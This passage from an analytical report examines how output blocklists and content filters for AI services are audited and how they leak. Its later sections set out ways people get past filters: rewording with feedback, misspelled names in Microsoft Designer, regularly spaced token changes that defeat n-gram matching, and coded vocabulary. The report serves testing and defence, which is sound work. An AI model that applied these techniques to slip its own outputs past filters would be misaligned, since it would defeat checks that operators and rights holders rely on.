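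Output filters were much less consistent. Of 349 queries whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 (8%) had their answers blocked in all five runs. There were only 240 queries in total, so the 349 must count some more than once, presumably because several services blocked answers to the same query.

The inconsistency probably arises because a model writes a new answer each time, and only some versions contain an item on the blocklist. DeepSeek's filter was consistent on "Who is the leader of China?" because the answer reliably included Xi Jinping's name. Kimi blocked answers to 82 queries at least once, but in only 203 of 410 attempts at those queries. An auditor who asked each question once would have found only about half of the 82.

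An answer that passed in another run was not necessarily a leak, because that version may have complied with the policy. Outsiders do not know exactly what each company means to forbid, so the study gives no leak rate.

Blocked answers had often already reached the user's machine, because the services send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. All five sent some or all of an answer before blocking it. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. Some appeared briefly on the screen before an error message replaced them. Baidu's service sent the whole answer, but the web page hid most of it. When a service blocked an answer after a web search, it had already sent the links it found, an average of 27 per query on Kimi. An auditor who looked only at the final screen would count all of these as successful blocks.

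By rewording, Ablove and colleagues got every blocked question past the filters and received a relevant answer.

### China's standard for keyword libraries

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers keyword lists for generative AI. The standard is recommended, not mandatory. The government issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance firm, it sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for a keyword library and lists 31 categories of safety risk.

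The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, which already had a section on keyword libraries, as CSET's translation shows. When Ablove and colleagues ran their tests in March 2025, the services had this guidance but no national standard. All five services had also changed since January 2025. The results therefore do not show whether the services meet the standard or how well their filters work today.

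A regulator can count the entries in a blocklist, but that number does not determine the share of prohibited outputs that get past the filter. A blocklist with 10,000 entries could still miss most wordings of what it is meant to stop.

### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

The isolation method starts with a message that the filter has blocked, so it reveals what is on the list. To find what the filter misses, testers have to start with texts they know violate the policy.

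*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tests hate speech filters on 3,728 short texts, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not, divided among 29 tests. Some tests check whether a filter still recognises hate when the spelling changes. Others check whether it leaves harmless texts alone, such as a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. The table shows results for two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

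| | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate on the hateful texts | 10.5% | 66.8% |
| Overblocking on the other texts | 51.8% | 13.4% |

With only the hateful texts, Perspective would have looked far better than SiftNinja. With only the others, it would have looked far worse.

Writing and labelling thousands of texts is slow. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, gets more tests from each labelled text. The tester changes the text and uses a rule for how the filter's verdict on the new version should relate to its verdict on the original, so the new version doesn't need its own label. For example, a filter that blocks "We will refund you" should also block "We will gladly refund you", because the added word does not change the promise.

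In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 real messages and identified eleven kinds of change that people make to characters, words or sentences. They made those changes to toxic texts and measured how often each moderation service failed to flag the new versions. The highest failure rate was 83.9% for Google's service, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's. When the researchers retrained a model on the altered texts, its failure rate fell to between 0% and 5.9%, but only for the kinds of change it had trained on.

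*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. All five missed hate speech that used coded or indirect language, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to decide whether a text was hateful. A learned classifier that relies on such words shares some of a blocklist's weaknesses.

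The test of guard models by Pinneri and Louizos was metamorphic too, since it checked whether paraphrases received the same verdict as the original.

### What a test with no leaks can show

Suppose testers give a filter *n* violating outputs and it stops them all. The leak rate might still be above zero. If it is *L*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *L*)ⁿ. The largest leak rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

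(1 − *L*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *L* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Violating outputs tested, with no leaks | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only violating outputs count towards *n*. If the shop's assistant writes 10,000 replies, 200 of them promise a refund, and the filter stops all 200, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.5%, not 0.03%.

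The tests must also be independent. Qwen blocked 33 queries on arrival in all five runs, for a total of 165 blocks. Since the same text always got the same verdict, the four repeats added almost no information about other wordings. Paraphrases can also depend on each other. Maiorano's 300 paraphrases came from 60 templates. If a filter had stopped all 300, the simple formula would give a bound of 1%. But if paraphrases of the same template always passed or failed together, there would be only 60 independent tests and the bound would be 5%.

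### Estimating the wordings nobody has seen

An operator who builds a list from past violations needs to know how many future ones will use new wordings. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

share of future violations with an unseen wording ≈ number of wordings seen exactly once ÷ number of violations observed.

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 replies that promise a refund, and 120 of them use a wording that appears only once in the collection. The estimate is that about 12% of future promises (120 ÷ 1,000) will use a wording the shop has not seen.

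This works because a reply removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its wording is absent from the other 999 replies only if it appeared once in the full collection. That is true of 120 of the 1,000 replies, so the chance is 12%.

If the shop's filter matches every wording collected so far and no others, 12% is also an estimate of the filter's future leak rate. This estimate depends on what counts as the same wording. If a different customer name or amount makes a wording new, nearly every reply will appear only once and the estimate will approach 100%. If the shop removes names and amounts before counting, the estimate will be lower, but the filter must also remove them before matching.

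Auditors of a hidden blocklist could estimate how much they have missed by counting the keyword combinations they have found only once. If 12% of the blocked WeChat articles in their sample each contained a combination found in no other article, about 12% of future blocked articles would contain a combination the auditors had not yet found. This estimate assumes that each article contains one combination and that the list does not change, but WeChat's list did change.

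### Adversarial tests and faulty judges

Both calculations assume that future violations will come from the same source as the tests. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing wordings based on what gets through. A filter might stop 99% of the promises an assistant makes by accident, but if someone finds one wording that passes and uses it every time, the leak rate for that person is 100%. The Good–Turing estimate also fails, because an adversary can choose wordings that are not in the collection.

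Results from a test set written to defeat a filter have the opposite error: they overstate how often the filter fails in ordinary use. The failure rates in *MTTM* come from texts that the researchers altered in ways likely to get past moderation, so everyday messages would probably leak less often. Testers who try to make every example different will also produce many wordings that appear only once, which makes the Good–Turing estimate high regardless of what the assistant tends to write.

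Someone also has to judge which outputs violate the policy. If the judge recognises a share *s* of the leaks, the upper bound after a test with no reported leaks rises from 3 ÷ *n* to 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). With 300 tests and a judge that recognises 80% of leaks, the bound is 1.25% instead of 1%. This correction works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the wording. If the judge and the filter both miss replies like "The £40 will be back in your account on Friday", testers could record no leaks however many such replies they test.

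A judge's false alarms inflate the leaked share most when violations are rare. In the shop's original example, the filter passed 9,700 permitted replies and 50 violating ones. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of permitted replies would add 97 false leaks to the 50 real ones. The leaked share would appear to be 1.5% instead of 0.5%, even if the judge caught every real leak.

A judge's errors can push the Good–Turing estimate in either direction. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 replies were not promises, and each had a wording that appeared only once. Removing them lowers the estimate from 12% (120 of 1,000) to about 7% (70 of 950). A judge may also miss unusual promises. If it missed 80, each with a unique wording, adding them to the original 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 19% (200 of 1,080).

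## Filters against copied text, names and fictional characters

An AI model trained on millions of books, songs and programs can memorise parts of them and repeat them in its output. A blocklist to prevent this is very long because it has to contain the protected texts themselves. A list of names and fictional characters is much shorter, but several people can share a name, and a character can appear without being named.

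### Checking every run of tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To detect copying, a filter checks whether each run of *n* consecutive tokens in the reply occurs in the protected text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines the same rule for cleaning training data, which rejects a text if any of its runs of *n* tokens is in the forbidden set. A smaller *n* makes the filter stricter. A reply of *T* tokens contains *T* − *n* + 1 overlapping runs, so a 1,000-token reply takes 951 checks at *n* = 50.

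Storing every run of text from a large library would take a lot of memory, so many filters use a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether a run is in the stored set. It uses hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

1. The operator starts with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. For each run in the protected text, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the operator sets those bits to 1.
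3. To check a run from a reply, the filter works out its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the run is not in the protected text. If all are 1, the filter reports a match.

A Bloom filter never misses a stored run, because bits set to 1 stay at 1. But it can report a false match if other runs have set all the same bits. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a Bloom filter on runs of 13 tokens to find duplicates in training data.

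With *m* bits, *N* stored runs and *k* hash functions, the chance of a false match is about (1 − *e*^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k* per check. Small chances add up over 951 checks:

| Bits per stored run | Hash functions | False match, per check | At least one false match in a 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.007% | 6% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00005% | 0.05% |

An operator can therefore make false matches rare by tripling the memory. More memory does not prevent matches on common phrases, because these phrases appear in both the protected text and many harmless replies. Avoiding these matches requires a larger *n*, which lets more copying through.

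### Twenty changes in a thousand tokens

Suppose a model reproduces a protected passage of 1,000 tokens but changes every fiftieth token, which is 20 tokens or 2% of the passage. The unchanged stretches are each 49 tokens long, so a filter with a 50-token window finds no match. Twenty is the minimum number of changes needed to avoid a match, because the passage divides into 20 blocks of 50 tokens and each block needs at least one change. With a 10-token window, the minimum rises to 100 changes, or 10%.

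The spacing of the changes matters as much as their number. If each token had an independent 2% chance of changing, a given 50-token run would stay unchanged with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the filter would almost certainly find at least one such run. At 10%, it would still catch about two passages in five. Exact matching therefore catches copies with randomly scattered changes fairly well, but does poorly when the changes are regularly spaced.

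Adding the altered versions to the index is impractical. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens.

### A filter that led to near copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built an exact filter for GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Their Bloom filter stored runs of ten tokens that appeared at least ten times in that data, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a filter containing every run of ten tokens.

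As the model wrote, the filter blocked any token that would complete a stored run, and the model used another. This kept stored runs out of the output but allowed near copies. In the failures, the filter had changed only a few tokens, for example one after every ten, and the rest followed the original. The filter itself thus produced the regularly spaced changes that defeat exact matching, without any adversary. Some of the changes were spelling errors, different punctuation or an "&" in place of "and".

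To measure near copying, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share. They counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy, a threshold they chose by reading examples. When the models wrote without the filter, this test found up to twice as many copied passages as exact matching did. If the policy forbids near copies, an exact filter would have had a leak rate of up to 50% on those outputs. However, they warned that BLEU can overcount or undercount near copies, and that a human reader might not see copying in every case. The filter reduced overall similarity to a BLEU score of around 0.6 for models of all sizes.

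Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, describe a later system that rewrites copied passages instead of replacing single tokens. It uses a Bloom filter to find quotations and a language model to reword them, repeats this several times, and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains. In a test on news articles, the longest string that any output shared with the original continuation was 542 characters with no filter, 73 with Ippolito and colleagues' method and 54 with rewriting. With refusals switched on, the system guarantees that no quotation above a chosen length gets through, but the guarantee does not cover close paraphrases, which a policy against near copies would also forbid.

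### Near copies from newer models

Cooper and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would continue a training passage, either exactly or with a few tokens changed. They counted a passage as extractable if that chance was at least 0.1%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were when near copies also counted. Exact matching therefore missed 45% of the extractable passages.

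When given the text before a passage in *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the passage exactly. Counting two slightly altered versions brought the total to 35.8%. A filter that blocked only the exact passage would therefore have a leak rate of at least 60% on exact and near copies of it.

Commercial chatbots have additional safeguards, but these did not always prevent copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening of a book, asked them to continue it, and measured how much of the book they reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches. In tests from August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, although the researchers did not try to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused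 until the researchers circumvented their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

Those figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the chatbots. Most of the experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text. People who use a chatbot for other purposes presumably see much less copying than researchers who ask for a famous book.

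The measured rate also depends on how long a match must be to count. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the standard version of GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from 81 books. They reported far more copying after further training, but their main measure counted runs as short as five words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that such short matches can be coincidences and that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In Liu and colleagues' largest set of tests, 76.6% of the words counted as copied were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of at least 50. However, chance matches in their controls were well below their results, so coincidence may not explain most of the short matches.

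### Matching filters in coding assistants

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has one of the best-known filters against copying. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues found that asking for a different coding style got memorised code past this filter. Copilot also produced near copies when they gave it text that appears often on the internet. Small errors, different capital letters and changes in whitespace, which the filter was supposed to ignore, were enough to avoid a match.

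According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter still compares the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The index does not cover private repositories or code published elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Even an exact copy can therefore pass if the original is too new or on another site.

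GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure counts only the copies that the filter catches, so a weaker filter would produce a lower figure.

Operators can also choose to show matches instead of blocking them. Copilot then gives the programmer links to the matching code and the name of any licence it found. GitHub notes that some Copilot products have no blocking mode and only show references. When Copilot works as an agent, the references go into the session log, so someone must read the log to see them.

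### Names shared by several people

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that certain names made it stop in the middle of an answer. The AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and says the first name filtered was probably Brian Hood, in 2023. 404 Media reported that "David Mayer" and the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, ended a conversation wherever they appeared in it. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to answer when asked who he is.

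The filter treated everyone named David Mayer the same way, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which one it was for. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that the company had not explained why.

If OpenAI's policy was to avoid false statements about particular people, the filter blocked too much, because it stopped answers about others with the same name and true statements about the intended person. It could also miss false statements that contained none of the blocked names, such as one about "the director of the Berkman Klein Center". 404 Media reported that disguising a name in the request did not get around the filter, as expected if the filter checked the reply.

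The operator could block a name only when a second detail, such as the person's job, also appears in the reply. This would let through most replies about other people with the same name, but like any rule that requires two matches, it would miss replies that left out or reworded the second detail.

### Characters without their names

A blocklist has no words to match in an image unless the picture contains text, so operators of image generators often filter the request instead. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this protects 50 well-known characters. The image model Playground v2.5 produced recognisable versions of about 30 of them when given their names, and about 24 when given 60-word descriptions that left out the names. For some characters, two generic keywords were enough. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests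 that named a character but sometimes drew the character from a description.

The researchers then tried two fixes on requests that named the character. In prompt rewriting, a language model turns the request into a more generic description before the image model receives it. A negative prompt lists things for the image model to avoid, in this case the character's name and ten associated keywords. The table shows how many of the 50 characters still appeared, averaged over three runs.

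| | No negative prompt | With negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 30.3 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten request | 14.3 | 4.3 |

Together, the two repairs removed most of the characters from the images but kept the general features users had asked for. The unsuccessful rewrites tended to keep more of the keywords associated with the character. With the original requests, using only the phrase "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt made no difference. The operator has to know which character to exclude, and He and colleagues assumed it could infer this from the request.

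A language model judged whether each character was recognisable, with 82.5% accuracy. At that rate it would make about nine mistakes in 50 images, so the final count of 4.3 is uncertain, but the large fall from 30.3 is probably real. The repairs worked less well on the video model VideoFusion, where the count fell from 28.3 to 11.3.

Companies have since replaced these models, but the problem is still disputed. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. LiFO's *Το Midjourney ζητά από το Χόλιγουντ να αποκαλύψει πώς χρησιμοποιεί το ίδιο* (2026, in Greek) reports the studios' claims that Midjourney produces instantly recognisable characters and could have built technical barriers, as it has for other kinds of content. Midjourney says that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, covers its training on publicly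 available images. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the judge indicated that he was inclined to let the studios argue that the company encouraged infringement.

The studios' complaints include selected images, which can show that leaks happen but not how often. Midjourney has asked for every prompt the studios' investigators entered before the studios sued, along with the resulting images. That record would show how often the investigators got a protected character, although their prompts would not represent ordinary use.

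### Which kind of copying the policy forbids

A policy against copying could forbid identical strings, substantially similar works or the use of anything recognisable, such as a character. Suppose a story-writing assistant produces 1,000 stories. Twenty repeat at least 50 tokens of a protected novel exactly, 15 others contain a close copy of a passage, and another 65 use the novel's main character in entirely new sentences. An exact filter with a 50-token window stops only the 20 stories with exact copies.

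| Policy forbids | Violating stories | Leak rate of the exact filter | Filter that fits the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs of 50 tokens | 20 | 0% | An index of protected runs |
| Substantially similar passages as well | 35 | 43% | A comparison that tolerates changes |
| Recognisable use of the character as well | 100 | 80% | A classifier that identifies the character |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same filter can be perfect or nearly useless depending on the policy. So even if a company says its filter blocks all verbatim copying, its model may still copy.

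Court rulings do not give operators a single definition either. In the United States, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot allegedly reproduced their code without its copyright notices. The trial court dismissed the claim because the programmers had not alleged identical copies. On 16 September 2026, an appeals court rejected that reasoning but upheld the dismissal. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote that Copilot could not have removed the notices because it creates new works that never contained them. Small cosmetic changes would not necessarily protect a company that copied a whole work and removed its notice, according to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* points out that the court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. The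 ruling therefore does not support treating 150 characters as a legal limit.

A Munich court went further in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court found that both the lyrics memorised inside the model and the lyrics in its replies were unlawful copies. An output filter can stop only the copies in the replies. To avoid the copies inside the model, a company would have to change how it trains the model. *Apertus* (2025) describes models trained to avoid memorisation, and tests found no verbatim recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. Deleting a text from the training data is less reliable, since *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* found that models could sometimes still complete it word for word.

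In July 2026 the Munich court also ruled against Suno, an AI music company. GEMA, the German music-rights organisation that brought both cases, had given Suno's program the lyrics, title and style of six songs but no information about their melodies. The court recognised original elements of the songs in the results and called them "substantially similar", according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. Because the case concerned only the music, Suno would have needed a filter that compared melody, harmony and rhythm rather than an index of lyrics.

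Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*, and Suno intends to, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. The Mondaq article also notes that, in a 2025 case about an image generator, the High Court of England and Wales took a different view of what counts as a copy. An operator that serves several countries may therefore need more than one policy, or one that is strict enough for every country.

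A stricter policy against copying still needs exceptions. Many open-source licences require programmers to include the full licence text, with the author's name and copyright notice, whenever they reuse the code. A filter that blocked every long match with public code would also block this required text.

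## How adversaries search for wording that passes

A leak rate measured on ordinary outputs does not apply when someone is trying to get an output past the filter. Suppose a customer wants the shop's assistant to promise a refund in writing so they can demand the money later. The customer can't write the assistant's replies, but can keep rewording the requests until a promise gets through. How soon that happens depends on the customer's skill at rewording, the number of attempts, the feedback from blocked attempts, and what the customer knows about the blocklist.

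### What each advantage is worth

An adversary's skill at rewording determines the chance *p* that a single attempt passes. Adversaries now get much of this skill from language models. In Maiorano's test, Gemini's paraphrases raised the pass rate from 90% to 98%.

More attempts help even an unskilled adversary. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5% and 50 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

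| Chance that one try passes | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

An adversary who can see which attempts pass can stop searching and reuse wording that works. Suppose two people each make 1,000 attempts with *p* at 5%. One can't see the results and keeps varying the wording, so about 50 attempts get through, a leak rate of 5%. The other sees each result, needs 20 tries on average to find a wording that passes, and repeats it from then on. About 981 attempts get through, a leak rate of 98%. An adversary who sees blocks can also work out which words caused them, using the same halving method that auditors used on WeChat.

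Someone with a copy of the list can test wordings on their own computer, for free and without leaving a record, and submit only one that passes. This helps most when people write the filtered text themselves, as medical providers do with their claims. The shop's customer gains less from knowing that "refund" is on the list, because they still have to persuade the assistant not to use the word.

### When tries are not independent

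The 92% figure assumes that every try has the same 5% chance of success, whatever happened before. But a blocklist always returns the same result for the same text, and similar wordings often fail together. Suppose half of all adversaries use an approach with a 10% chance per try and the other half use one that never works. The average chance is still 5%, but only about 50% of adversaries succeed within 50 tries.

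The formula can also overstate a filter's strength, because people learn from failure. If the chance that a try passes starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each block, the probability that at least one of 20 tries passes is 96%, compared with 64% if the chance stays at 5%.

An adversary can also get another chance to pass an output filter by repeating a request word for word, because the model's answer varies, as it did in the audit of Chinese AI services.

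An operator will therefore learn more by letting testers search with feedback and counting how many searches succeed within 50 tries than by measuring one try and applying the formula.

### A reader more capable than the filter

A string matcher compares characters, but the model behind it can usually understand a request that is misspelled, written in another language or phrased as a hint. The model can therefore recover a meaning that the filter missed, and some proofs about weak filters and strong models rely on this gap. When the filter checks replies instead of requests, the customer reading the reply can recover the meaning that the filter missed.

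In one study, OpenAI's image generator blocked all 240 plain-English prompts for misleading political images of real people, but reworded prompts passed in up to 86% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (January 2026). Keyword lists explain only part of this, since the study, *PC²* (2026), notes that such systems often also have a language model revise or soften risky prompts. One fix cut the success rate to between 14% and 18%. A strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt, but it also blocked ordinary political requests, in some cases every one the researchers tried.

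Disguising a message has a drawback for the adversary when the filter understands language as well as the reader does. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each at five strengths, to make 700 versions. They tested whether seven language models could still recognise the misinformation and, separately, recover the original words.

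Replacing an average of 2.7 words with code words hid half of the statements from detection by GPT-4o-mini, but after just one replacement, the model could recover the original word in only 40% of cases. The model could still read most altered spellings, and it still flagged over 80% of the statements with five words altered. Neither method both hid the statements and kept them clear to the model. A string matcher is a much weaker detector, so changing one letter can be enough to evade it while every reader still understands. The researchers did not test human readers, who may understand a code word from context or from having seen it before.

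### Coded vocabulary on social platforms

On social platforms, once a substitute for a sensitive word seems to get past the filter, other users copy it, so newcomers don't have to experiment. Researchers call these substitutes algospeak.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell films, taken from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. Zhao counted only this kind of substitution, so the true shares are higher. Still, most sensitive words appeared unaltered. Words about killing were altered most often, but only 5.5% of the time.

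Other studies have found coded language in more harmful content. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found it in the text of at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos that Douyin and its rival Kwai recommended to teenagers. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared online communities for romance games aimed at women. Slang, abbreviations and substitutions made up 40% of the distinct toxic phrases it detected on Weibo and 23% of those on Reddit. Some people use slang and abbreviations for other reasons, so these figures are not counts of deliberate evasion.

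Much of the vocabulary may be a response to filters that don't exist. Zhao restored a sample of captions to their original wording and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. Of 171 words that creators had altered, 110 (64%) were flagged by neither tool. The tools only guess at what platforms block, so the true share of needless alterations may differ. A Douyin vice-president said that some of the supposed bans were rumours and that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce. Creators kept altering words, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust in the platform.

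YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny having lists of banned words, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). In August 2025, thousands of people posted about protests against US immigration raids but referred to the protests as a "music festival", believing platforms would otherwise hide the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence of such suppression. Viewers enjoyed understanding the code, which made the posts popular, and their popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

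Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested a similar belief by tracking 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour in April 2026. They found no sign that TikTok was moderately or heavily suppressing either side on Donald Trump or on Israel and Palestine. They had too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion on that topic.

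Creators have some grounds for suspicion. BBC News reports that Meta openly suppressed political content between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that TikTok removed several of the comedian Alex Pearlman's videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day and rejected his appeals. Pearlman began using a nickname for Epstein, but found that many viewers didn't know whom he meant. Since platforms don't disclose how they rank or filter posts, outsiders can't tell what share of coded language evades a real rule.

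Evidence on how fast substitutes spread is mostly anecdotal. The "music festival" code caught on in the same month as the protests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by early June 2025 TikTok had blocked searches for a hashtag linked to extreme dieting, a move some critics dismissed as "digital whack-a-mole". Later that month, Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that similar content was still on the platform. That could have happened without new code words, since blocking a search does not remove the videos.

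### Microsoft's image tool in early 2024

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft could not confirm that Designer had produced the images on X, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

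People reportedly got around Microsoft Designer's safeguards by misspelling celebrities' names and avoiding explicitly sexual language. Microsoft then strengthened its text filter, and 404 Media confirmed that these methods no longer worked, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*.

In March, a Microsoft engineer wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission with concerns about the image generator. CNBC reported that the generator had produced violent and sexualised images, some in response to phrases from the abortion debate. Microsoft then blocked more prompts, and Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, confirmed that "pro choice" and "pro life" now triggered a refusal. Both phrases have many harmless uses, and blocking them does not stop other prompts that might produce the same images.

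The March images differed in kind from the January ones, so the episode doesn't show that the same people got around the first repair. Both times, though, Microsoft acted on particular wordings only after someone had made them public.

### Public and secret lists

Medicare has tried both publishing its rules and keeping them secret. After the Iowa test of commercial software, HCFA staff wanted the agency to develop and own any new rules, partly so that it could keep publishing every forbidden pair. GAO objected that no law required publication. The public insurers for military families and veterans told providers only the categories of rule, with examples. An executive at one software company told GAO that the company would refuse a contract that made its rules public.

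HCFA changed course and signed a two-year, $20 million contract with the software company HBOC, according to Relias Media's *HCFA turns to commercial software to verify claims*. On 1 October 1998, HCFA began using 241 of HBOC's rules without publishing them. Gastroenterology Coding Alert reported that HCFA said it withheld the rules because HBOC owned them and because it needed to stay ahead of "unscrupulous providers".

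The American Medical Association called the rules "black box edits" and passed a resolution against them. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, even the contractors that processed claims could not see the rules, so they denied payments without explanation. HCFA's administrator accepted that doctors needed enough information to understand the payment policy. *Why a little black box is generating a big fuss* describes a compromise HCFA suggested, in which selected doctors would review a paraphrased version of the rules.

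HCFA did not renew the contract. From 1 October 2000 it stopped using rules that were closed to public comment or disclosure, and said it would look for contracts without confidentiality terms, according to Ob-Gyn Coding Alert's *No More Secret Ob/Gyn "Black Box" Edits*. Doctors could not recover payments they had already lost. Doctors objected on grounds of fairness, and the episode did not show whether secrecy had reduced gaming. The savings estimated from the Iowa test don't show this either, because the system tested there contained millions of rules and HCFA licensed only 241.

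Publishing the rules helps honest providers bill correctly the first time, contest denials and point out bad rules. It also shows dishonest providers which pairs are missing and which rules a modifier can set aside. If the list is secret, dishonest providers have to submit real claims to find out, which takes time and leaves a record. But each denial still reveals something about the rules, as each blocked message did to the auditors of WeChat's secret list.

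The case for publishing is stronger when honest users write the text that the filter checks. A doctor needs the pair table to prepare a bill, but the shop's customer has no honest use for a list of words the assistant can't say. The shop can keep the list private and still tell customers that its assistant cannot promise refunds. Users of social platforms are more like the doctor, and Zhao argues that opaque moderation encourages them to distort their language even on harmless subjects.

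### Making the search harder

An operator can also target the search directly, for example by suspending an account after three blocked tries. At *p* = 5%, an adversary has a 14% chance of getting something through before the suspension. With 17 accounts, however, the adversary gets 51 tries and the chance returns to 93%. Rate limits are weaker still, since a patient adversary can wait between tries, as in Maiorano's test.

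The shop would also suspend honest customers. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of permitted replies, independently of one another, a customer who receives 50 replies has a 1.4% chance of at least three blocks. Among 100,000 such customers, the shop would suspend nearly 1,400. In practice, most false alarms would affect customers asking about refunds, because the assistant's correct answer, "I cannot promise a refund", contains the blocked word.

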